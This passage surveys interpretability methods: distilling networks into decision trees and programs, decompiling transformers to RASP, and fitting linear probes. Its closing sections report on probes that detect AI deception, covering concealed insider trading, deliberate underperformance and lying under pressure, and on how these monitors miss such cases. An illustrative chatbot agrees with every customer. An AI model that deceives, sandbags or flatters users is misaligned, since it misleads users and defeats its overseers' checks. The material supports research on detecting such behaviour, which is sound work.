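The weight measures how much the worst possible action would lower the expected score. Suppose a controller is balancing a pole on a cart and can expect 150 more points. If the pole is about to fall and a wrong push would leave only 2 points, the state's weight is 148. If the pole is upright and a wrong push would lose only one point, the weight is 1. VIPER therefore tolerates disagreement in states where a wrong action loses few points.

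Bastani and colleagues use an imaginary corridor to show why this is better than minimising the disagreement rate. The largest reward, T, is down a side turning near the left end, and a slightly smaller reward, T − α with α below 1, is at the right end. The ideal player walks left and takes the turning. A player that always walks left disagrees with the ideal player in only one state, but it misses the turning and earns nothing. A player that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward.

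In their experiments, they compared rewards:

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Running with a simulated "half-cheetah" | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three rewards are the maximum possible. In Atari Pong, the tree used seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, not the pixels. DAGGER, an earlier algorithm that doesn't use the weights, needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to play Pong perfectly.

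The toy version of Pong has one paddle, and the player loses if the ball gets past it. Each leaf of the tree gives a fixed action, and the ball moves in a straight line between bounces, so the whole game can be written as a set of linear inequalities. Bastani and colleagues used Z3, a program that either finds values satisfying such inequalities or proves that none exist, to search for a starting position from which the tree would lose. Although the tree had played perfectly in tests, Z3 found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Adding one question at the top of the tree fixed this, and so did lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

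The original network didn't fail from that starting position, so if the tree had been meant to explain the network, the counterexample would have been a false alarm. The proof for the repaired tree wouldn't have helped either, since it doesn't apply to the network, and Bastani and colleagues say they can't tell whether the network fails from some other position. They avoid both problems by running the tree in place of the network. The proof then covers the system that moves the paddle, and disagreement with the network can lower the score but can't invalidate the proof. This resembles Rudin's advice to use a readable model, except that the model is first trained to imitate a network.

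The safety claim now depends on whether the engineers wrote down the right property and modelled the world correctly. For the cart and pole, the proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. In a second version of the task, where the cart no longer had to move right, neither the tree nor the network was stable, meaning that neither settled at its target, because the reward had only required the pole to stay up. A network may also have useful behaviours that nobody thought to specify, and a tree can lose these and still pass every check. So disagreement between the tree and the network can be treated as just a loss of performance only for the properties that someone has verified.

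Replacing the network also requires a tree that performs well enough. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that trees with 64 nodes matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games but failed to control two simulated walking robots. In Atari Pong, trees of the same size played about equally well with and without VIPER's weights. Their trees could test the difference between two features, which may explain why this result conflicts with that of Bastani and colleagues.

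Kohler and colleagues object that VIPER's trees have too many rules for people to interpret. That is a fair criticism of a 769-node tree as an explanation, but it doesn't affect the proofs, which a computer checks.

### When no small tree will do

Allowing trees to test differences between features was critical to the Atari results of Kohler and colleagues. A Pong player needs to know whether the ball is to one side of the paddle, which means comparing two positions. Suppose a network outputs "yes" whenever y is greater than x, with both spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tree that can only compare one feature at a time with a fixed number approximates the diagonal boundary with a staircase. Cutting x into 25 equal strips and choosing one cut-off for y in each strip gives 50 leaves and a disagreement rate of 1%. Reducing this to 0.1% in the same way takes 500 leaves. A tree that tests whether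 y − x is positive needs only two leaves and never disagrees with the network.

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) prove a general result about how the depth of a tree depends on the questions it can use. They show that exactly one of three cases holds for any given yes/no function and set of simple questions. Their example is a function that tests whether a point lies inside a ball. In two dimensions, the ball is a disc, and each question is about which side of a straight line the point is on.

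- Some accuracy is out of reach. If every line has to be vertical, the tree can't distinguish a point inside the disc from one directly above it. When half the inputs are at each point, every tree is wrong half the time.
- Every accuracy is reachable, but no general bound on depth exists. If the lines can have any direction, a tree can approximate the disc as closely as desired under any given distribution. But the distribution can concentrate the inputs ever closer to the edge, where the tree needs more and more lines to follow the curve.
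- One fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution. This happens if no input ever falls within some fixed distance outside the disc. A polygon whose edges stay inside that gap then separates the two answers perfectly.

For a disc of radius 1 and a gap of width 0.1, an octagon fits, so a tree that checks the octagon's sides one by one has depth 8. A gap of 0.01 requires 23 sides, and a gap of 0.001 requires 71.

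Surprisingly, nothing lies between the last two possibilities. No function needs, for example, one more question each time the permitted disagreement halves. To see why, suppose that trees of some depth d can beat a coin toss by a fixed margin under every distribution. A theorem from game theory then implies that, for any finite set of inputs, some weighted mixture of these trees puts more weight on the right answer than the wrong one for each input. A majority vote among r trees drawn from the mixture gets every input in the set right, where r depends on the margin and the questions but not on the accuracy required. Attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, produces one tree of depth r × d that computes the vote. If the finite set is a large enough sample from the distribution, this tree's disagreement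 rate on the distribution itself is also as low as desired.

The argument requires the set of allowed questions to have finite "VC dimension", a limit on its complexity that lines and single-feature cut-offs satisfy. For richer sets of questions, Bressan and colleagues prove only that the depth grows at most logarithmically as the permitted disagreement shrinks. They also don't show how to find the tree, which may be different for each level of accuracy. The fixed depth can be enormous too. Any function of 20 yes/no features has an exact tree of depth 20 or less, but a tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves.

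Scores are harder to match than answers. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) proves this for the reverse task, in which a network imitates a tree. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A tree's score jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary, while the network's has to rise continuously. Kumar measures the complexity of the network's function by its "Radon total variation", which reflects how large the weights have to be. With one input, a function that rises from 0 to 1 over a width w has a Radon total variation of 2/w, which is 20 for a width of 0.1, 200 for a width of 0.01, and infinite for a jump. Kumar proves that an exact match also requires infinite Radon total variation for box-shaped regions with any number of inputs, so a network with a fixed limit on it can't get arbitrarily close to the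 tree's score.

Matching the tree's answers is much easier. Kumar constructs a smooth score of finite cost that equals 1 inside the box and is lower everywhere outside, so a cut-off at 1 reproduces every answer. This doesn't limit how well a tree can imitate a network, but a similar mismatch arises there. A tree gives one score per leaf, so it can't exactly match a smoothly varying score, even if it gets every answer right.

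### Exact trees and what they explain

A single decision tree can exactly reproduce some complicated models, such as a random forest, which is a collection of trees that vote on the answer. Each tree in the forest compares single features with fixed cut-offs, and together these cut-offs divide the input space into a finite grid of boxes. The forest gives the same answer throughout each box, so a single tree that tests enough cut-offs can match it on every input.

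Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, look for the smallest such tree. They prove that this is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and that even checking whether a given tree is exact is NP-hard. Their algorithm finds the best tree for a region by combining the best trees for its parts. They ran it on forests of ten trees, each with a depth of at most three, for six datasets:

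| Model | Average depth | Average number of leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (all ten trees) | 3 at most | 51 |
| Exact tree with the least depth | 9.3 | 567 |
| Exact tree with the fewest leaves | 11.8 | 227 |
| Least-depth tree after pruning | 7.4 | 33 |

Running time grew exponentially with the number of features. Vidal and Ferry still list scale as a major obstacle, although they note that solvers for one widely used class of optimisation problem have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

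Pruning removes every split that has training examples on only one side. On breast cancer data, this cut the average tree from 2,279 leaves to 36. Losing a leaf does no harm if it covers only impossible cases, such as pregnant men, but pruning also removes possible cases if the training data has no example of them. If the lender's data had no applicants from row 8, pruning could remove the leaf that an auditor needs to see. Vidal and colleagues report that average accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%, but this doesn't measure agreement with the forest, because two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

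Neural networks usually have slanted or curved boundaries, which no finite tree of single-feature tests can match exactly. A tree can match a ReLU network exactly if its tests can use weighted sums of all the inputs. The tree tests whether each unit is on or off, layer by layer, and then whether the output is above the cut-off. But for a network with 100 units, this tree has depth 101 and could have more than 10³⁰ leaves. Its tests are also just the network's own calculations, so someone who couldn't understand the network wouldn't understand the tree either.

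An exact tree can be useless as an explanation even when the function is simple. Consider a network that computes whether a string of 20 bits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any bit changes the answer, so an exact tree that tests one bit at a time has to test all 20 on every path, which gives it 1,048,576 leaves. Each path only lists the bits of one input, and a reader could study thousands of paths without noticing that the answer depends on whether the number of ones is odd.

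## Distilling a program

A decision tree needs over a million leaves to tell whether 20 bits contain an odd number of ones, but one line of Python can do it by adding up the bits and taking the remainder after dividing by two. Programs can count, loop and compare any two parts of an input, so they are much more compact than trees for many functions. They are also harder to find, because there are so many possible programs. To get around this, some researchers have tried writing code that imitates the network part by part. Others have tried translating the whole network exactly into code, then cutting the code down until people can read it.

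### Imitating attention heads

Hayes and colleagues write programs for attention heads, which are components of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attention head moves information between them. For each token, the head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on, and these weights add up to one. In most language models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The weights for a text of n tokens form an n × n table,

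A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d),

where Q and K each hold d numbers per token, calculated from the previous layer's activations. QKᵀ gives a score to every pair of tokens, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one.

The explanation of a head is a Python function that takes the text and returns its own table of weights, Â. To get one, Hayes and colleagues recorded the head's weights on simple children's stories and gave a summary of the strongest ones to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote a candidate function. They then showed Claude where the function had done best and worst, and asked for one revision. Doing this for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

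Their overlap score is called "intersection over union":

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â),

where both sums run over every entry in the tables. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.7, the previous token 0.2 and the current token 0.1, and the program puts all the weight on the first token. The smaller values add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score for this row is 54%, although the program places 70% of the weight correctly. In general, a program that places a share s of the weight correctly scores s/(2 − s). A score of 69% therefore means that about 82% of the weight is in the right place.

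| Model | Heads | Mean overlap of best program | Effect on perplexity, compared with deleting the same heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 69% | Less damage at every level tested |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 74% | No clear difference up to about a quarter of heads |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | Less damage at every level tested |

The "best program" is the one in the whole library that fits the head best, and it is rarely the one Claude wrote for that head. In TinyLlama, the programs written for each head had a mean overlap of only 28%, and for 99.9% of heads another program did better. The paper's appendix gives lower means for the best programs than the table does, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, so the table's figures may be slightly too high. Many of the best programs are very simple. A large share of GPT-2's heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever the text is about.

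Hayes and colleagues tested whether the programs could replace the heads by running each model with the programs' weights in place of the heads' own, starting with the heads that the programs fit best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing between ten equally likely tokens, and a 16% increase would raise it to 11.6. The network still determined what information each head copied, so the programs explain only which tokens the head copied from.

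### Comparing the damage with deletion

The 16% increase may be small because the heads hardly matter. Hayes and colleagues checked this by deleting the same heads in the same order. In TinyLlama, deleting heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone. The researchers think most of these heads are "attention sinks", which put their weight on a token such as the first one and contribute almost nothing to the output.

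The comparison also weakens their claim that the programs almost completely capture what up to 30–40% of heads do. They base this claim on six question-answering tests, where replacing that many heads with programs didn't significantly reduce accuracy. But deleting the heads gave nearly the same accuracy as replacing them, until about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's had been removed. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence, because replacing heads always gave better perplexity than deleting them.

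Another of their comparisons is too easy to pass. When they gave each head a program from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. A wrong program can be far worse than no program, so beating one doesn't show that an explanation is good.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran a similar test with explanations in English. They worked on one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. A feedforward layer processes each token separately. They trained a more readable substitute for the layer. The substitute has 32,768 features, only 32 of which are active on any one token. One language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature, and another read the explanation and the text and predicted how active the feature should be. Paulo and Belrose then fed these predictions back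 into Pythia in place of the real values.

With the readable substitute alone, Pythia predicted text about as badly as an earlier version that had seen only 25% of the training data. With predicted activities for every feature, it was only as good as a version that had seen 10–15% of the data, which was about as bad as replacing the layer's output with zero. Replacing a random selection of features was worse than zeroing the output. Calibrating the predictions with the true distribution of activities was better than zeroing it, and the researchers expect that more calibration data would help, but this was too expensive to check.

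They blame false positives. If the predictor wrongly marks just 1% of the inactive features as active, it adds about 327 false features to the 32 real ones. Its actual error rate was around 20%, or over 6,500 false features per token. Calibration removed many of these, but also some of the real ones. An explanation such as "words about sport" can sound right to someone reading it beside a few matching examples and still be far too vague to run.

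Low damage is therefore evidence for an explanation only if deleting the same parts does more damage. If replacing some heads with programs raises perplexity by 16% and deleting those heads raises it by 20%, the programs account for only a fifth of what the heads contribute. If deleting the heads raises it by 160%, the programs account for nine tenths.

In the loan example, suppose the network checks whether an applicant has both a home and a past default, and approves anyone who passes this check or has a steady income. A researcher explains the check with a program that always returns "no". If row 8 describes one applicant in a thousand, replacing the check with this program changes only 0.1% of decisions. Deleting the check changes the same decisions, so the program has explained nothing. The check also causes the network's one serious fault, so a small average effect doesn't make a component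 safe to ignore.

Neither team says much about which inputs account for the remaining disagreement. Hayes and colleagues break it down by head. They report that many heads score below 60%, that some programs produce patterns that the head doesn't have, and that poorly fitted heads probably explain most of the accuracy lost from replacing many heads. But accuracy doesn't measure fidelity, and each test had only 200 questions, so an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about seven points. Paulo and Belrose report medians because the effect was far larger on some prompts than on most, but they don't describe those prompts, which an auditor would want to read first.

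### Translating the whole network

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start with a program that is exact and far too long. RASP is a small programming language, introduced in 2021, whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. Their version has four main operations:

- **Select** scores how well each earlier position matches the current one, for instance by whether both hold the same token.
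- **Aggregate** turns these scores into weights and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions.
- **Element-wise operations** apply a function to each position separately, as feedforward layers do.
- **Project** turns the result into a score for each possible next token.

One recovered program came from a small transformer trained to copy a list with no repeated numbers. Given 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, the transformer has to write out the same list. The program records the number just before each position. It then finds the earlier position whose preceding number matches the current one, and outputs the number there. After writing 23, for example, it finds the position that follows 23 in the original list, which holds 6, and writes 6. Extra rules handle the start and end. Researchers studying language models by hand had already found this mechanism, called an "induction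 head".

The exact translation is possible because a transformer's activations are sums. At the first layer, the activations at each position are a token vector plus a position vector. To score a pair of positions, a head multiplies their two sums, which expands into four products: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each product becomes a separate select line. Repeating this expansion through the later layers gives every route through the network its own variable.

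Layer normalisation gets in the way. This step subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation, which changes with the input, so the sum no longer splits into separate parts. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can take the place of the changing part:

(x − x̄)γ / √(σ²(x) + ε) + β → (x − x̄)γ′ + β,

where x̄ and σ²(x) are the mean and variance of the activations, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and γ, β and γ′ don't depend on the input. They prove that if this substitution leaves the network's outputs unchanged, the translated program computes exactly the same function as the network. For real networks it holds only approximately, so some disagreement can enter here.

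The program grows quickly with the number of layers. A network for finding the most frequent letter in a string translates into 56 lines if it has one layer of four heads, but 16,201,616 lines if it has four such layers. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, because every head makes a new version of each existing variable and the feedforward step then doubles the total.

Huang and colleagues shorten the program in three steps:

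1. They put an adjustable gate on each connection. Closing a gate replaces the information that flows through it with a constant. Training keeps the outputs close to the network's but charges a price for every open gate, much as Vidal and Ferry charge for complexity. (Researchers also use this kind of pruning to isolate circuits.) It begins with whole components and moves on to finer connections, so nobody has to write out 16 million lines. The same training sets the constants for layer normalisation.
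2. They try to replace each feedforward operation with a simple function from a library, such as one that keeps only the largest entry.
3. They try to replace the tables of numbers in the select and project lines with simple patterns, such as "same token" or "previous position". If no pattern fits, they push the numbers towards zero and round them.

Distilling the two networks for the most-frequent-letter task produced the same three-line program. It computes each letter's share of the string, uses the shares as scores and outputs the letter with the highest score. The program matched the smaller network on 99% of test inputs and the larger one on 100% after rounding.

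### What a 90% match leaves open

Huang and colleagues call a program "causally faithful" if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs, a threshold they say they chose "based on common sense". On algorithmic tasks such as copying and sorting, a match means that the program and the network predict the same token at every position that counts. On formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, it means that they allow the same set of next tokens at every position. Both tests are stricter than the 90% threshold suggests. Sorting 75 numbers, for example, takes 76 predictions, including the end marker. If mismatches were independent, the program would have to agree with the network on about 99.86% of individual predictions to match on 90% of inputs.

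But Rudin's worry about the 10% of inputs an explanation gets wrong applies here too, since the threshold doesn't limit which inputs fall in that 10%. Bakalova (2026), in a companion article with the same title, describes the programs as "universal algorithms" that aren't tied to particular input lengths. The code can handle many lengths, but the match figures come from random samples of up to 150 tokens, so they don't prove that a program is correct on every input.

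A program that matches a network's outputs isn't necessarily the one the network runs, as with the two loan procedures. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers that check whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10, some by sorting the list and others by looking for duplicates. All were at least 96% accurate, but comparing their internal activity clearly distinguished the two approaches.

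Huang and colleagues offer stronger evidence than matching outputs, because their program starts as an exact rewriting of the network and they test its parts by intervening on them. But they also train the constants and refit many of the feedforward operations to reproduce the network's outputs, which could hide differences between how the program and the network work. When they repeated the pruning with different penalties for complexity, 11 of the 21 networks yielded at least two different programs that scored above 90%. Most of these differences were modest, since for 17 of the 21 networks each run kept either a subset or a superset of the same connections.

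The average match stayed at about 95% after the final simplification, but two programs scored well below that. One, for finding the majority in three interleaved strings, fell from 92% to 80% when simple patterns replaced its tables. Another, for counting from one number to another, fell from 94% to 86%. Both finished below the paper's threshold, although other networks for the same tasks gave programs that stayed above it. Huang and colleagues don't say on which inputs the two programs failed to match their networks.

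They did examine disagreement by length, training their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and testing them on up to 150. For eight algorithmic tasks, at least one network kept working on the longer inputs, and they recovered programs for all eight. For the other three tasks (copying strings with repeated symbols, binary addition, and telling whether the number of ones is odd), no network did, and the method failed. On formal languages, the method succeeded for 9 of the 14 networks that generalised to longer inputs and none of the 3 that didn't. The link between generalising and yielding a program isn't perfect, though. When they retrained networks for the interleaved task with ten random seeds, none generalised well, but two still yielded programs.

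Huang and colleagues tested whether the earlier failures came from trying to match erratic behaviour on long inputs. They took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and required the program to match the network only on the short ones. This worked for three networks. The other three still yielded no simple program, even for inputs they handled almost perfectly. Where the method worked, the program couldn't explain the network's failures on long inputs, because the two behave differently on those inputs.

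Huang and colleagues regard these failures as a discovery about transformers, since a network that relies on a patchwork of rules of thumb may have no short program to recover. That seems right, but it limits the method's use for safety, because auditors most need to understand networks that go wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and the method usually fails on those networks. Huang and colleagues also doubt that any simple program could describe a whole language model, though they think one might describe how it does a particular task.

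### Networks built for extraction

Developers can avoid some of these problems by designing the network so that code is easy to extract. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained modified transformers for this purpose in *Learning Transformer Programs*. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) took the idea further with their Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code*.

The Discrete Transformer keeps each quantity as a separate number, whereas an ordinary transformer mixes many kinds of information in the same activations. Each attention head can only copy a number from one position to another, and each small feedforward unit usually takes just two numbers as input. These choices are soft at first, so a head can blend several positions, but they harden during training until each head picks out a single position.

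Zhang and colleagues then test whether each head follows one of two patterns: copying from a fixed distance back, or copying the largest or smallest recent value. For each feedforward unit, a search program looks for a short formula that fits its inputs and outputs. They assemble the pieces into Python, working backwards from the output and dropping anything with a very small weight. From a network trained to compute XOR on the last two bits, they obtained code that simplifies to

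y = a + b − 2ab,

where a and b are the two bits. This gives 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

On 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted code was right every time after rounding. It was right 99% of the time for adding binary numbers, 98% for checking brackets, 67% for a task called "div_3" and 2% for a physics task called "magnetic". These figures compare the code with the correct answers, not with the network's, so they don't show whether the training or the extraction failed. Zhang and colleagues also left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, which makes the overall success rate look better. They examined the heads that fitted neither pattern and found that these had negligible weight or duplicated other information, so leaving them out didn't change the program's logic.

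The design also affects which algorithm the network learns. On a task that simulates a spring, the network usually learned to calculate each output y(t) from the two previous outputs and the current input x(t):

y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t).

When Zhang and colleagues hid the two previous outputs, it learned a different rule:

y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1).

Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so the two rules produce the same sequence from matching starting values. Someone who saw only the outputs couldn't tell which rule the network used, but the extracted code shows it. However, developers have to choose this restricted design before training. Zhang and colleagues have tested it only on small networks, and some calculations that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

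## Fitting a linear probe

Trees and programs imitate the answers of a network, or of one of its parts. A linear probe stands for something else, namely one property that the network may represent, such as whether a sentence is false. The network's answer plays no part in fitting it. A researcher builds a probe in four steps:

1. Collect inputs and label each one 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't.
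2. Run the network on each input and record one layer's activations as a list of numbers, the vector h.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that make the score w·h + b high for inputs labelled 1 and low for inputs labelled 0.
4. Choose a threshold and flag every input that scores above it.

Step 3 is usually logistic regression, which turns a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. If h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1, the score is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. Real layers have thousands of activations for each token, and the probe needs a rule for combining the tokens' scores, such as averaging.

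With a lower threshold, the probe detects more of the inputs that have the property but raises more false alarms. Many papers report AUROC instead of choosing a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random input with the property scores higher than a random input without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Three things a probe can disagree with

Suppose customers ask a shop's chatbot, "This phone is waterproof, isn't it?", and the chatbot always replies "yes". A researcher trains a probe on one of the chatbot's layers to predict whether the phone is waterproof. In the training examples, every newer phone was waterproof and no older one was, and the probe has learned to detect the phone's age instead.

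| Phone | Label: waterproof? | Network's internal record | Probe's reading | Network's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (newer) | yes | yes | yes | "yes" |
| B (newer) | yes | no | yes | "yes" |
| C (older) | no | yes | no | "yes" |
| D (older) | no | no | no | "yes" |

The probe matches the human label on all four phones, but it matches the network's internal record only on A and D. It differs from the chatbot's replies on C and D. Even a probe that read the internal record perfectly wouldn't predict the replies, because the chatbot agrees with every customer.

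Which disagreement matters depends on what the probe is for. A shop that wants to catch false replies needs only the label, so this probe would do, at least until a newer phone came out that wasn't waterproof. Someone looking for lies needs to know whether a reply contradicts the network's internal record. The probe would wrongly flag the reply about C, which was false but matched the record, and miss the reply about B, which was true but contradicted it. An engineer who wants to change the replies needs to know which activations they depend on.

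Real networks don't come with a column for the internal record, so researchers have to infer it.

### Random labels

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing became popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to find out what language models had learned about grammar. High accuracy was hard to interpret, because a flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their probes read a word's part of speech from a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's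 accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe is a tenth of a percentage point more accurate on the real tags and far better at memorising, so its extra accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4.

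Low selectivity doesn't always discredit a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that got 74% of the random tags right, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. Each random tag depends only on the word it is assigned to, and a language model's activations usually encode which word that is. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is also unlike natural language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control.

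High selectivity doesn't prove much either. If the researcher gave each phone a random label, the age-reading probe would do badly on the random labels and well on the real ones, so it would look selective. A better control targets the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning succeed when copied into another run. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, so they were using more than position. If the researcher similarly shuffled labels among phones of the same age, the phone probe would do exactly as well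 on the control as on the real task, which would reveal that it relies on age.

No choice of control labels can establish that the network uses what the probe reads.

### Pushing along the probe's direction

A researcher can test whether the network uses the direction w by changing the activations and watching the output. The simplest intervention replaces the activation vector h with h + αw, where α sets the size of the change. This raises the probe's score by α times the squared length of w, whatever the network does. If the network's answers depend on w, they should change as well.

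Probes often find information that doesn't affect the network's output. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered whether a statement was true with perfect accuracy, but pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction produced no consistent trend in how often the model answered truthfully. This was tested at four strengths, with 1,000 trials each. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches both ways in a network that counts objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the image that showed the objects, but replacing those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

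*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains how the fitting method can cause this. Take a probe for a quantity, fitted by ordinary least squares, and suppose that the activations vary along uncorrelated directions. The weight on each direction is then

(covariance with the target) / (variance of the activations).

Suppose the network uses a direction along which the activations have variance 1 and covariance 0.9 with the target, so the probe's weight on it is 0.9. Along another direction, which the network ignores, the activations have variance 0.0001 and, by chance, covariance 0.0005 with the target. The probe's weight on this useless direction is 5. That weight hardly affects the probe's accuracy, because the activations barely vary along that direction, but it mostly determines the probe's direction, w. A push along w has less than a fifth of the effect on the network that an equal push along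 the useful direction would have.

Ridge regression adds a constant λ to the variance in the denominator. With λ = 0.01, the weights become 0.89 and 0.05, and nearly all of the push is in a direction the network responds to. *Pretty Linear Liars* recommends choosing λ by how well interventions work, which is sensible for a probe meant to explain or edit the network.

Inspecting a probe's weights can't replace intervening on the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) broke a truth probe down into sparse features, which are directions that people can more easily name. They found that the features closest to the probe's direction aren't necessarily the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

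Interventions can mislead too. A null result doesn't prove that the network ignores the property, because the intervention may be too weak or the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. A strong intervention can move activations outside their normal range and change the output for unrelated reasons. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* notes that even when replacing activations changes the answer, it remains unclear whether they carried reliable information about the property or just some intermediate signal. A claim that a network represents a property and acts on it therefore needs evidence from both probes and interventions.

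### Probes that look for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a widely copied deception probe in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. The model gets an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, then the same factual statement in either case, and the probe learns to tell which instruction the model got. The probe never sees the last five tokens of the statement, so it can't simply rely on whether the statement is true. It reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. On one dataset, it missed 4% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary ones, according to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026).

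Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and tested it on ten deception datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.984 on a dataset where the model had plain instructions to lie, 0.518 for deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 where the model was under pressure to contradict facts it had learned. A value below 0.5 means that honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies. Because Gemma is a different model from the original, these results don't refute the earlier figures, but they show that the recipe can't be trusted on a new model without testing.

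Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations may encode each kind of deception in a different direction, or the probes may have learned incidental cues in each dataset. *Rift* (2026) raises a similar concern about its own probe, which may have learned the template of the lying prompts. That probe was trained on lies about one subject and detected lies about others with an AUROC of 1.000. Natarajan and colleagues raised their mean AUROC to 0.797 by matching the training instruction to the type of deception, although they picked the best match after seeing the results. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that adding more types of lie to the training data doesn't reliably help.

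The labels can also be wrong, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows that many models trained as test cases don't meet this condition. That makes earlier successes and failures hard to interpret, since a detector might be marked wrong for correctly finding no lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) compared each answer given under pressure with what the model said in a neutral setting, then had GPT-5 review the apparent lies. About a quarter of the labels changed. Their detectors were whole language models, not linear probes, but had the same trouble with new inputs, with an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data and 0.70–0.75 on other types.

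### Probes that watch for misuse and high stakes

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. They trained on synthetic examples from GPT-4o and tested on six other datasets, including medical notes and mental health conversations. Their best probe gives each token a linear score and averages the scores using learned weights. Its mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at a 1% false alarm rate it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. The best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55%, using vastly more compute.

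Some errors were easy to understand. The probe flagged a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, although human annotators mostly agreed with GPT-4o. Adding as few as 32 examples from the intended setting improved the probe noticeably.

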